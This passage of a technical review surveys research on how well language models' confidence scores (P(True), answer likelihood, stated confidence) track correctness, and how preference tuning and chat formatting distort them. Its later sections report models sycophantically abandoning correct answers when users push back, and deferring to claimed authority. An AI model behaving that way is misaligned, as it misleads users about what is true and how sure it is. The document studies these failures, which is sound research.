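| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 53% | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 44% | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 47% | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 27% | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40% | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

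On ARC-Challenge, P(True) had a much higher AUROC than averaged likelihood for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. For Qwen-7B, the 95% interval for the gain was 0.29 to 0.37. But averaged likelihood was close to chance there, so it was an easy baseline to beat. P(True)'s lead over summed likelihood was 0.13 for Qwen-7B and about 0.07 for the other two. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all five models.

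The difference matters for selective prediction. If Qwen-7B were allowed to get at most 10% of the questions it answered wrong, it could answer 46% of ARC-Challenge using P(True), compared with 33% using summed likelihood and 1% using averaged likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 12% using summed likelihood, but only 0.3% using P(True) and 0.4% using averaged likelihood.

P(True) failed for two models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama gave higher scores to its wrong answers than to its right ones in most pairs. The DeepSeek model, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, did worse with P(True) than with averaged likelihood on both benchmarks, although it is about as large as Qwen-7B. Neither model got more than 28% of ARC-Challenge right, about what guessing among four options would give. The DeepSeek model normally reasons before it answers, so reading a verdict from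 its first token may also have hurt its results.

Phalod also tried a prompt that presented the task as an audit of the answer. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROCs under the two prompts differed by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, the audit prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548, which was below that of averaged likelihood, to 0.620, which was slightly above it. Qwen-7B's AUROC was almost unchanged, and TinyLlama's was still only 0.372.

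P(True) ranked answers better than likelihood did, but it was not better calibrated. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for averaged likelihood and 0.16 for summed likelihood. Phi-2 was an exception, with an ECE of 0.06 for P(True) and 0.13 for each likelihood.

The comparison with summed likelihood is flawed because the two scores apply to different answers. P(True) judged the options chosen by averaged likelihood, while Phalod evaluated summed likelihood on the options that summed likelihood chose. On ARC-Challenge, those options were more often correct for the three stronger models. For Qwen-7B, 23.5% of the most confident 80% of answers were wrong, so accuracy was at least 61.2% even if all the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 60.2% for averaged likelihood. This helps explain why summed likelihood had the lower area under the risk-coverage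 curve for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B despite its lower AUROC. A fair test would have P(True) judge the answers that summed likelihood selects.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. A shared misconception fits this pattern, since it would raise P(True) for a wrong answer. But it would also raise the answer's likelihood, so it doesn't explain why summed likelihood held up better than P(True) on TruthfulQA.

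### Which tokens count as the answer

When a response contains more than a short answer, its likelihood depends on which tokens the researcher includes. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared the options on three sets of math problems with five open models. Averaging token likelihood over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging it over the final number in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Once the reasoning has led to a number, the model is nearly certain to write that number, even if an earlier step was wrong.

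P(True)'s calibration generally fell between that of the two likelihoods. It had a lower ECE than the likelihood of the final number in 11 of the 15 combinations, with one tie, but a lower ECE than the likelihood of the whole response, calculated from average log-probabilities, in only 5. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time, and the ECE was 0.62 for the final number, 0.33 for P(True) and 0.32 for the whole response. ECE measures calibration, so these results don't show which score ranks answers best.

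Ma and colleagues also found that computing P(True) by adding the verification question directly after the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, reduced the number of tokens to process by 88% and gave a comparable ECE.

Including more tokens in the likelihood doesn't always help. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a 2-billion-parameter model answer in a fixed format with a short answer field and a longer explanation. Averaged likelihood had an AUROC of 0.80 over the short field and 0.64 over the whole output. Nearly all their questions asked for a phrase from a given passage, so the formatting and explanation probably added mostly noise, whereas the extra tokens in the math problems were the steps that determined the answer.

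### Comparing questions and comparing answers

An answer's likelihood is more useful for identifying which questions a model gets right than for picking the best of several answers to the same question. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured the relation between summed log-likelihood and correctness for Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks, using eight ways of generating text.

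Within a benchmark, responses with a higher likelihood were usually correct more often. This correlation was strongest on MATH500, a set of math problems, and tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. It was negative for base models on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions about their form. Models with further training had mostly positive correlations, even though base models are reputed to be better calibrated.

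Among 32 responses to a single question, the correlation was negative about as often as positive, and it averaged near zero on every benchmark except MATH500. Giving likelier responses more weight in a vote on the final answer often did worse than counting each response equally. Settings that made a model produce likelier text didn't reliably make it more accurate.

The relation between likelihood and P(True) suggests a reason. Responses to one question may express the same belief in different words and at different lengths, so much of the variation in their likelihood comes from $s(y)$. The model's beliefs vary more between questions. Differences in wording should affect P(True) less, but that alone doesn't make it good for choosing between competing answers. Song and colleagues found almost no gain from filtering a model's answers to factual questions by a nearly identical score.

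### Combining the two scores

Phalod, Ma and colleagues, and Srey and colleagues all treat P(True) and likelihood as alternatives, so their comparisons don't show whether combining the two would beat either one alone. Phalod's results suggest that the best weighting of the two would depend on the task, since P(True) was the better ranking signal for the stronger models on ARC-Challenge, while summed likelihood was better on TruthfulQA.

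A plain average of P(True) and the likelihood would fail on questions with many right answers. If a model that knows the composite numbers is asked to name one, the correct answer 51 would score only about 0.5, because its likelihood is 0.014 and its P(True) is near 1. It would be better to combine the logit of P(True) with the average log-likelihood, using weights fitted on graded answers. This could help only where the two scores make different mistakes, so it would not correct a misconception that raised both.

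Meyer and colleagues test a related method that averages a model's stated confidence with the share of three extra samples that match its answer. Matching the samples by content avoids penalizing unusual wording. The weights are fixed in advance, so the method needs no graded answers, but it has the same weakness as the plain average. If a model is asked for a composite number and answers 51, three more samples would seldom include 51, so even a stated confidence of 1 would usually become 0.5.

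Rodriguez and colleagues instead combine the signals by training a model so that its likelihoods, corrected for wording, rank pairs of answers in the same order as its verdicts. The training also uses some graded examples. On instruction-following, programming and concept classification tasks, this raised the AUROC of the corrected likelihood by up to 7.3 percentage points over the best earlier method of this type. They chose tasks on which the verdicts were already better than the likelihoods, so the gain shows that training can add information from the verdicts to the likelihoods, but not that using both would beat the verdicts alone.

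## What preference tuning does to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues got their main results from base models, but most people use models that have also been preference-tuned. This tuning can push P(True) towards 0 and 1, which makes it overconfident, but rescaling the scores corrects this fairly easily. Tuning can also change which answers score higher than others, which rescaling can't fix. Tests of tuned models usually find poor calibration. There is less evidence on how much the ranking worsens and which stage of training is responsible.

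### How reward can favor confidence

In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model, often with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right, this training pushes the language model towards overconfidence.

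Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses in which one was marked as better and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two responses were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with high confidence, even if the response was bad. When the better response had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models ranked the worse response first much more often than they did without the scores.

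Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to tune Llama3-8B. On GSM8K, the tuned model's ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than after standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A control run with the same prompts and the original reward model was less well calibrated, so the change to the reward model contributed to the improvement in calibration.

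But the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't be the whole explanation. Standard PPO in these experiments used prompts that didn't ask for a confidence score, so few responses would have included one. The tuned models still had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than the models they started from.

A more general bias against hedging may contribute. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one public reward model scored plain answers 4.03, answers that expressed certainty 0.82, and answers that expressed doubt −1.86. Benchmarks can also discourage hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model optimized for its benchmark score should always guess.

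Leng and colleagues measured the confidence that models stated in writing, not P(True). Judging an answer true also expresses confidence, so the same pressures could plausibly raise P(True), but this is an inference.

### Why rewarded verdicts move towards 0 and 1

Even an unbiased reward can harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* argues that reinforcement learning moves probability to whatever earns more reward, even if only slightly more, while supervised training, like pretraining, teaches the model to match the frequencies in its data.

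A simplified case makes the difference exact. Suppose a model is trained on verdicts about a group of answers that it can't tell apart, and a share $b$ of them is right. Let $p$ be the P(True) it gives to all of them. Supervised training on the correct verdicts minimizes the average loss

$$-b\log p - (1-b)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = b$, so the trained model is calibrated.

Reinforcement learning might instead give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is $bp + (1-b)(1-p)$. If $b$ is above 0.5, this keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1, even when only 51% of the answers are right. Developers usually restrain the process with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $g_0$ is the starting model's gap between the logits of "True" and "False", and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best gap is

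$$g = g_0 + \frac{2b-1}{\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of responses, and here each pair would consist of the correct verdict and the wrong one. The best gap is then

$$g = g_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

where $\beta$ again controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The table shows the resulting P(True) for a starting model that was perfectly calibrated, with $\beta = 0.1$ in both formulas.

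| Share of answers that are right | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The order of the scores is the same in every column, so AUROC would not change. Under DPO, every logit gap is 11 times as large, so a temperature of 11 would restore the original scores exactly. Under reinforcement learning, the gaps grow by different factors, so a temperature of 5.9 would restore the 0.60 but turn the 0.90 into 0.85.

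These formulas assume that training rewards verdicts directly and reaches its optimum. Ordinary preference tuning rewards whole responses, perhaps few of them verdicts on an answer, so its effect on P(True) is less predictable.

### What one temperature can repair

A logit gap of 5 gives a P(True) of 0.993. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 2.5 reduces it to 2 and lowers P(True) to 0.881. Whether this corrects P(True) depends on how tuning produced the gap of 5.

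Suppose that before tuning, a right answer had a gap of 2 and a wrong answer had a gap of −1. The table shows three changes that would each raise the right answer's score to 0.993.

| Effect of tuning | Right answer, tuned | Wrong answer, tuned | Right answer at 2.5 | Wrong answer at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies both gaps by 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Adds 3 to both gaps | 0.993 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
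| Adds 3 to one gap and 7 to the other | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the temperature restores both original scores. In the second, the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, but only subtracting a constant would bring the wrong answer back below 0.5. In the third, the wrong answer now scores higher than the right one, and neither correction can restore the original order.

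Kadavath and colleagues ran a brief test of temperature scaling on models they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that the tuning had mostly sharpened the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature scaling can't remove.

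None of the three evaluations had a model judge its own sampled answers, so they didn't test whether temperature scaling would repair P(True) in tuned models, though the result makes that plausible. The models also date from 2022, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

Later work found that one temperature isn't always enough. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) reports that the damage RLHF does to calibration varies, and trains a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The tests used two 7-billion-parameter chat models and, on multiple-choice questions, took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters instead of a True/False verdict. Applied to P(True), a temperature that differs between prompts could change how answers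 rank by confidence, for better or worse.

### The 2023 result for ChatGPT

In 2023, Tian and colleagues measured P(True) for ChatGPT on TriviaQA, SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. P(True) had an ECE of 0.164, 0.312 and 0.470 respectively, and temperature scaling barely changed it. How often ChatGPT repeated an answer was a better-calibrated measure of confidence on all three datasets.

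This seems to conflict with the successful repair in 2022. One possible explanation is that Tian and colleagues had to estimate P(True) from ten sampled verdicts. If the true score is 0.993, all ten verdicts will be "True" about 94% of the time, which gives an estimate of exactly 1. Temperature scaling can't change an estimate of exactly 1 or 0, because the corresponding logit gap is infinite and remains infinite when divided by 2.5. With direct access to the logits, the same scaling would have lowered the score from 0.993 to 0.881.

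The TruthfulQA figure fits this explanation. A very high temperature moves every score other than 0 and 1 close to 0.5, where the ECE is the distance between 0.5 and the model's accuracy. That distance is close to 0.47 only if the model is right about 3% or 97% of the time. At less extreme accuracies, some temperature should have reduced the ECE noticeably unless many estimates were exactly 0 or 1. But the result also depends on how Tian and colleagues fitted the temperature, so this is only a possible explanation.

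### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran their MMLU test, in which six base models judged every option, on the tuned versions of those models. Each tuned version judged the options twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once in its chat format. The chat format presented the option as the model's own earlier reply, which has a separate effect on the score. The table gives the ECE of P(True).

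| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Tuning raised the ECE of all six models, but by very different amounts. Gemma 3 4B accounts for much of the average increase. Without it, the averages would be 0.11, 0.21 and 0.21. The chat format had a small average effect because it made calibration worse for three models and better for the other three, and these changes largely cancelled out.

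The tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.65 in the chat format. A model that gave every option a P(True) of 0.9 when only one in four was right would have about the same ECE. Temperature scaling could only pull such a model's scores down towards 0.5, and a score of 0.5 for every option would still give an ECE of 0.25.

Tuning worsened the calibration of the models' option probabilities as well as their verdicts. When the same models chose among lettered options, the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after tuning and to 0.22 with the chat format, although accuracy improved.

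Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure AUROC, but their Brier scores give some indication of how much useful information was left. Assigning 0.25 to every option gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Four of the six base models beat that, but in the chat format only the tuned Llama 3.1 70B did, with 0.1825. Its Brier score was 0.099 as a base model and 0.103 when tuned but still given the plain prompt, so nearly all of the increase came with the chat format. The switch to the chat format raised its ECE much less than its Brier score, which suggests that the model also became worse at telling right options from wrong ones.

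Other tuned models rank their answers well despite poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* measured P(True) on TriviaQA for five tuned models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, and ECE from 0.18 to 0.41. The paper had no base models for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether tuning reduced the AUROC.

The way researchers compute P(True) can also make a tuned model's ranking of its answers look worse than it is. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the probability of "Yes" alone had an AUROC of 0.52, but renormalizing over "Yes" and "No" raised it to 0.78. Researchers who compare base and tuned models using only the probability of "Yes" could mistake a change in how the model formats its replies for a reduced ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

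### Why stated confidence won in 2023 and lost in 2026

Tian and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in writing was typically better calibrated than scores based on token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for every model, before and after tuning and in both formats. In the chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.61 for percentages, and 0.50 for verbal phrases such as "somewhat high". For the tuned Gemma 3 4B, however, verbal phrases were better calibrated than P(True).

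These results are compatible because the studies differ in three ways. They tested different models. Tian and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's P(True) from a handful of samples, while the newer study read it from the logits. Tian and colleagues also scored answers that the models had given, while the newer study scored every option, three-quarters of which were wrong.

The choice of items alone could reverse the ranking. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 90%. If 80% of its own answers are right, the ECE is 0.10. If it instead rates all four options of each multiple-choice question, the ECE is 0.65. The ECE of P(True) rises less with this change if P(True) is lower for obviously wrong options.

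The newer result is therefore good evidence that P(True) works better than a stated percentage on a mixture of right and wrong options, but weaker evidence about which score to use for a model's own answers.

### Which stage of training does the harm

Comparing base models with released tuned models can't show which stage of training caused a difference, because a released model has usually been through several. The rise in average ECE from 0.10 to 0.27 is the combined effect of everything the developers did after pretraining.

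Earlier evidence suggests that more than one stage of training contributes to overconfidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that the main causes were instruction tuning and synthetic training data. Leng and colleagues compared models that had been through supervised training with versions trained further with PPO or DPO. The models' stated confidence varied widely before preference tuning and was mostly at the top of the scale afterwards. Preference tuning can therefore add to overconfidence, at least in the confidence a model states in its written output.

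*Know When You're Wrong* includes P(True) in a controlled comparison of three training methods. It trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised training, one with DPO, and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The data included the model's own right and wrong answers, with the correct verdict for each. GRPO rewarded correct verdicts, and DPO used correct verdicts as the preferred responses and wrong ones as the rejected responses.

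The study used P(True) on three of its seven benchmarks: GSM8K, TriviaQA, and a version of TriviaQA that comes with documents.

| Training | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, with documents | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.069 | 0.255 | 0.158 | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Supervised | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
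| GRPO | 0.052 | 0.191 | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.123 | 0.629 | 0.851 | 0.850 |

Supervised training was clearly the best on both measures. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE on all three benchmarks, and GRPO also raised the AUROC on all three. These P(True) results mostly don't match the paper's abstract, which states that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The clearest harm was the fall in AUROC on GSM8K after DPO, but only about 6% of that model's GSM8K answers were wrong, so the AUROC there depends on relatively few errors.

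The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence. That can't explain the change on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.4% with GRPO and fell to 53.3% with DPO. Sorting the answers by P(True) and dividing them into ten equal groups gives a better explanation. The table shows accuracy and average P(True) for seven of these groups on TriviaQA.

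| Group | Starting model | GRPO | DPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 17%, 0.00 | 14%, 0.00 | 14%, 0.00 | 5%, 0.12 |
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 18%, 0.00 | 15%, 0.23 |
| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 30%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.31 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.29 | 44%, 0.46 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 67%, 0.96 | 62%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 7 | 74%, 1.00 | 79%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 |
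| 10 (highest) | 94%, 1.00 | 96%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 | 98%, 0.94 |

The starting model's scores jumped from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 30%. After GRPO and DPO, the scores were still extreme, but the jump came at about 50%. The formulas above predict this for rewarded verdicts, since the term that depends on $b$ changes sign at 0.5. The GRPO run used a very weak penalty, with a $\beta$ of 0.001. If 51% of a group of answers were right, the formula would add 20 to the logit gap, enough to turn almost any score into 1.

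The new position of the jump also affects how well temperature scaling can correct the scores. In the starting model, group 4 was right 34% of the time but had an average score of 0.98, and no temperature could bring scores like that below 0.5. After GRPO, the average score was on the correct side of 0.5 in every group, so a single temperature should be able to remove much more of the error. The paper did not test this.

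Extreme scores are hard to use even when their order is informative. In the starting model, the top six groups all had average scores that rounded to 1.00, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. Their scores differed by too little to show at that precision, and an estimate from ten sampled verdicts would miss the differences entirely. Extreme scores also make thresholds hard to set. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions below it only from 25% to 31%.

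The success of supervised training here is consistent with the finding that instruction tuning harms calibration. Supervised training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, so its effect on P(True) depends on those data. In this experiment they contained graded verdicts on the model's own answers, which are what P(True) should predict. Ordinary instruction data consist mostly of good responses, so a model that learns to imitate them sees few examples of answers it should reject.

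The experiment is limited as evidence about normal training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how further training affects a model whose scores are already extreme. All three copies also received graded verdicts, which ordinary preference data lack. A more informative test would measure P(True) on the same answers after each stage of ordinary training. Leng and colleagues' models would suit this test because versions from before and after preference tuning are public.

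## Effects of who gave the answer and of user pushback

A base model reads a verification prompt as one stretch of text and, as Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022, can't distinguish its own answer from one written by someone else. A chat format labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and developers train the model to write the assistant's messages. When a chat model judges an answer, these labels indicate who supposedly gave it.

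The labels are only text, however, so whoever writes the prompt can put any answer in the assistant's turn, including one the model would never have given. Researchers can therefore change an answer's apparent author without changing the answer.

### The same answer in two places

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two prompts on the tuned versions of the six models from their earlier comparison with base models. One prompt was the chat format from that comparison, with the answer in the assistant's turn. The other put both the question and the answer in the user's message. The models judged all four options of every MMLU question with each prompt.

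P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and its ECE averaged 0.098 higher.

| Model | Rise in P(True), assistant's turn over user's | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 points | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 points | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 points | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7 points | 0.19 | 0.15 |
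| Gemma 3 4B | 31 points | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 points | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Qwen3 4B is the exception, because its confidence changed a lot but its ECE hardly changed. The lower scores given when the answer was in the user's turn were probably too low for some answers.

The other two ways of asking for confidence were more sensitive to the answer's position. Stated percentages rose by an average of 18 points and verbal phrases by 27. The prompts for those two methods also changed "the answer" to "your answer", so the speaker label may not account for the whole difference.

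The gap also appeared on other tasks and in one commercial model, GPT-5.2. The first three rows of the table show averages over the same six models.

| Test | Rise in P(True) | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.5 points | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 points | 0.071 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 points | 0.063 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 points | 0.077 |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, ECE rose by 0.294 for Qwen3 4B but by only 0.004 for Gemma 3 27B, which was not statistically significant.

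The main MMLU test exaggerates the problem in one respect. Only one option in four was right, whichever turn it appeared in, so the turn gave the models no information about whether an answer was correct. In normal use, an answer in the assistant's turn is one that the model chose, and these models chose the right option for 58% to 83% of the questions, so giving such an answer extra credit would usually be sensible. The tests without listed options are less open to this objection because the models judged a single answer to each question. The ECE gap on MMLU was 0.063 in that form, compared with 0.098 when the options were listed.

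### Confidences that should add up to 100%

Exactly one of the four options is right, so coherent confidences in them should total 100%. Averaged over the models, the totals ranged across the three methods from about 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and from about 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. The lowest total in each range appears to belong to P(True), since the two differ by about 63 points, four times P(True)'s average gap of 15.8 points.

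A total also sets a minimum for the calibration error. If the four confidences add up to a total $S$ on average, the mean confidence is $S/4$ and the share of right options is $1/4$, so

$$\text{ECE} \geq \frac{|S - 1|}{4}$$

A total of 198% means an ECE of at least 0.245, and 135% means at least 0.09.

This check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. It can show that confidences are wrong, but confidences can total 100% and still be wrong. A model that knew nothing could pass by giving each of four options 25%, and a model that always gave 100% to the same wrong option would also pass. The check also needs mutually exclusive options, which open-ended questions rarely have.

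### Trust in itself or doubt about the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias". On their account, the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. They argue that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, is not the main influence, because answers in the user's turn should then have received the higher scores.

That argument holds for these prompts, but they do little to encourage sycophancy because they present the answer as part of an exercise and the user never claims to believe it. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) varied how confident the user sounded when suggesting an answer and found that this strongly affected how much sycophancy influenced the model's answers and certainty.

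How the source is described also matters. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models wrong answers endorsed either by a "verified source" or by a user claiming to be an expert. The verified source's endorsement overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the models, and in most models it had more influence than the user's. They measured how often answers changed, so these percentages don't carry over to P(True), but the results make it unlikely that "user" is a neutral label.

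All six tuned models had a lower ECE with the answer in the user's turn than with the plain prompt, which names no speaker. The average difference was about 0.08. Excess trust in their own answers alone would not explain this, because neither prompt presents the answer as the model's own. Since these models were mostly overconfident, labeling the answer as the user's may by itself have lowered their confidence. The two prompts also differ in format, so this evidence is only suggestive.

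A better test would attribute the answer to a third party. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, but measured the probability of the option a model had chosen rather than P(True). Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, picked one of two latitudes for a city and then answered again, with its first choice either visible or replaced by "xx". Showing the first choice raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21. The model changed its answer in 13% of cases when its first choice was visible and in 33% when it was hidden.

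The researchers then told the model that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. The model now changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. This supports the ownership explanation, because seeing the first answer made the model less likely to change it only when the prompt presented that answer as the model's own. For this test, the researchers reported how often the answer changed, not P(True), so whether P(True) would behave the same way is still open.

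### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking about it. On MMLU this lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, which closed about half of the gap to the base models' average of 0.096. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and the overconfidence that comes from tuning remains. Both Llama models ended up slightly better calibrated than their base versions, but Gemma 3 4B still had an ECE of 0.40, compared with 0.02 for its base version.

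Putting the answer in the user's turn may also help a model separate right options from wrong ones. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B had a Brier score of 0.103 with the plain prompt, 0.183 with the answer in the assistant's turn and 0.116 with it in the user's turn. Most of the chat format's harm to this model's scores therefore came from where the answer was placed. Even with the answer in the user's turn, however, four of the six models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by always predicting 0.25.

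Moving the answer out of the assistant's turn takes little extra computation, but it requires a new prompt. Ma and colleagues avoided that computation by leaving the answer in the assistant's turn and adding the verification question directly after it.

A more serious risk is that the remedy overcorrects. It lowers confidence whether or not the model was overconfident, so a model that was well calibrated on its own answers would become underconfident. Anyone adopting it should first compare both placements on graded answers from the intended task.

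### What happens when the user replies

A user may question an answer before anyone measures the model's confidence in it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 TriviaQA questions and continued each conversation in four ways. The user asked again, agreed with the answer, challenged it and suggested a wrong answer, or challenged it and suggested the right one. The model then answered a second time.

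The table shows accuracy after the second answer and the average change in three confidence scores. Accuracy on the first answers was 59.5%. Likelihood is averaged per token.

| User's reply | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Challenges, offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
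| Challenges, offers the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

P(True) was the only score that remained stable when the user's reply added no information. Stated confidence fell after every kind of reply, even when accuracy rose by 25 points. Likelihood rose after every kind of reply, probably in part because models assign higher probability to text that has already appeared in the conversation.

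When the user pushed for a wrong answer, the model abandoned 30 correct answers, and P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. Since the score can't start above 1, the replacement answers must have averaged 0.155 or less, so the model generally judged them to be probably false. A system that compared the scores before and after the pushback could detect many of these cases and restore the first answer, although Tran didn't test this.

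Those 30 answers account for about half of the overall fall of 0.26 in P(True). P(True) fell by 0.17 on answers that were wrong both times, and the reported averages imply that it also fell by about 0.14 on correct answers that the model kept despite the pressure.

Tran describes P(True) as responding to explicit contradiction, but it must also respond to the content of the user's suggestion. The user's challenges had the same wording whether the suggested answer was right or wrong, and P(True) fell on average only when the suggestion was wrong. When the user suggested the right answer and the model switched to it, P(True) rose by an average of 0.15.

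Tran also compared how well the scores worked before and after the user pushed for a wrong answer, using the 195 questions on which the model stated a readable confidence both times.

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

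Likelihood and P(True) ranked the first answers equally well, but only P(True) ranked answers as well after the pushback. The lower ECE of stated confidence is weak evidence of improvement, because the model's average stated confidence remained about 0.3 below its accuracy.

These pushback results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of trivia questions. In a later check on four other models, P(True) also changed by no more than 0.03 when the user asked again.

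A fall in confidence after a challenge isn't a fault in itself, since the user may know something. Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how large the fall should be because they told the model how reliable its adviser was. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

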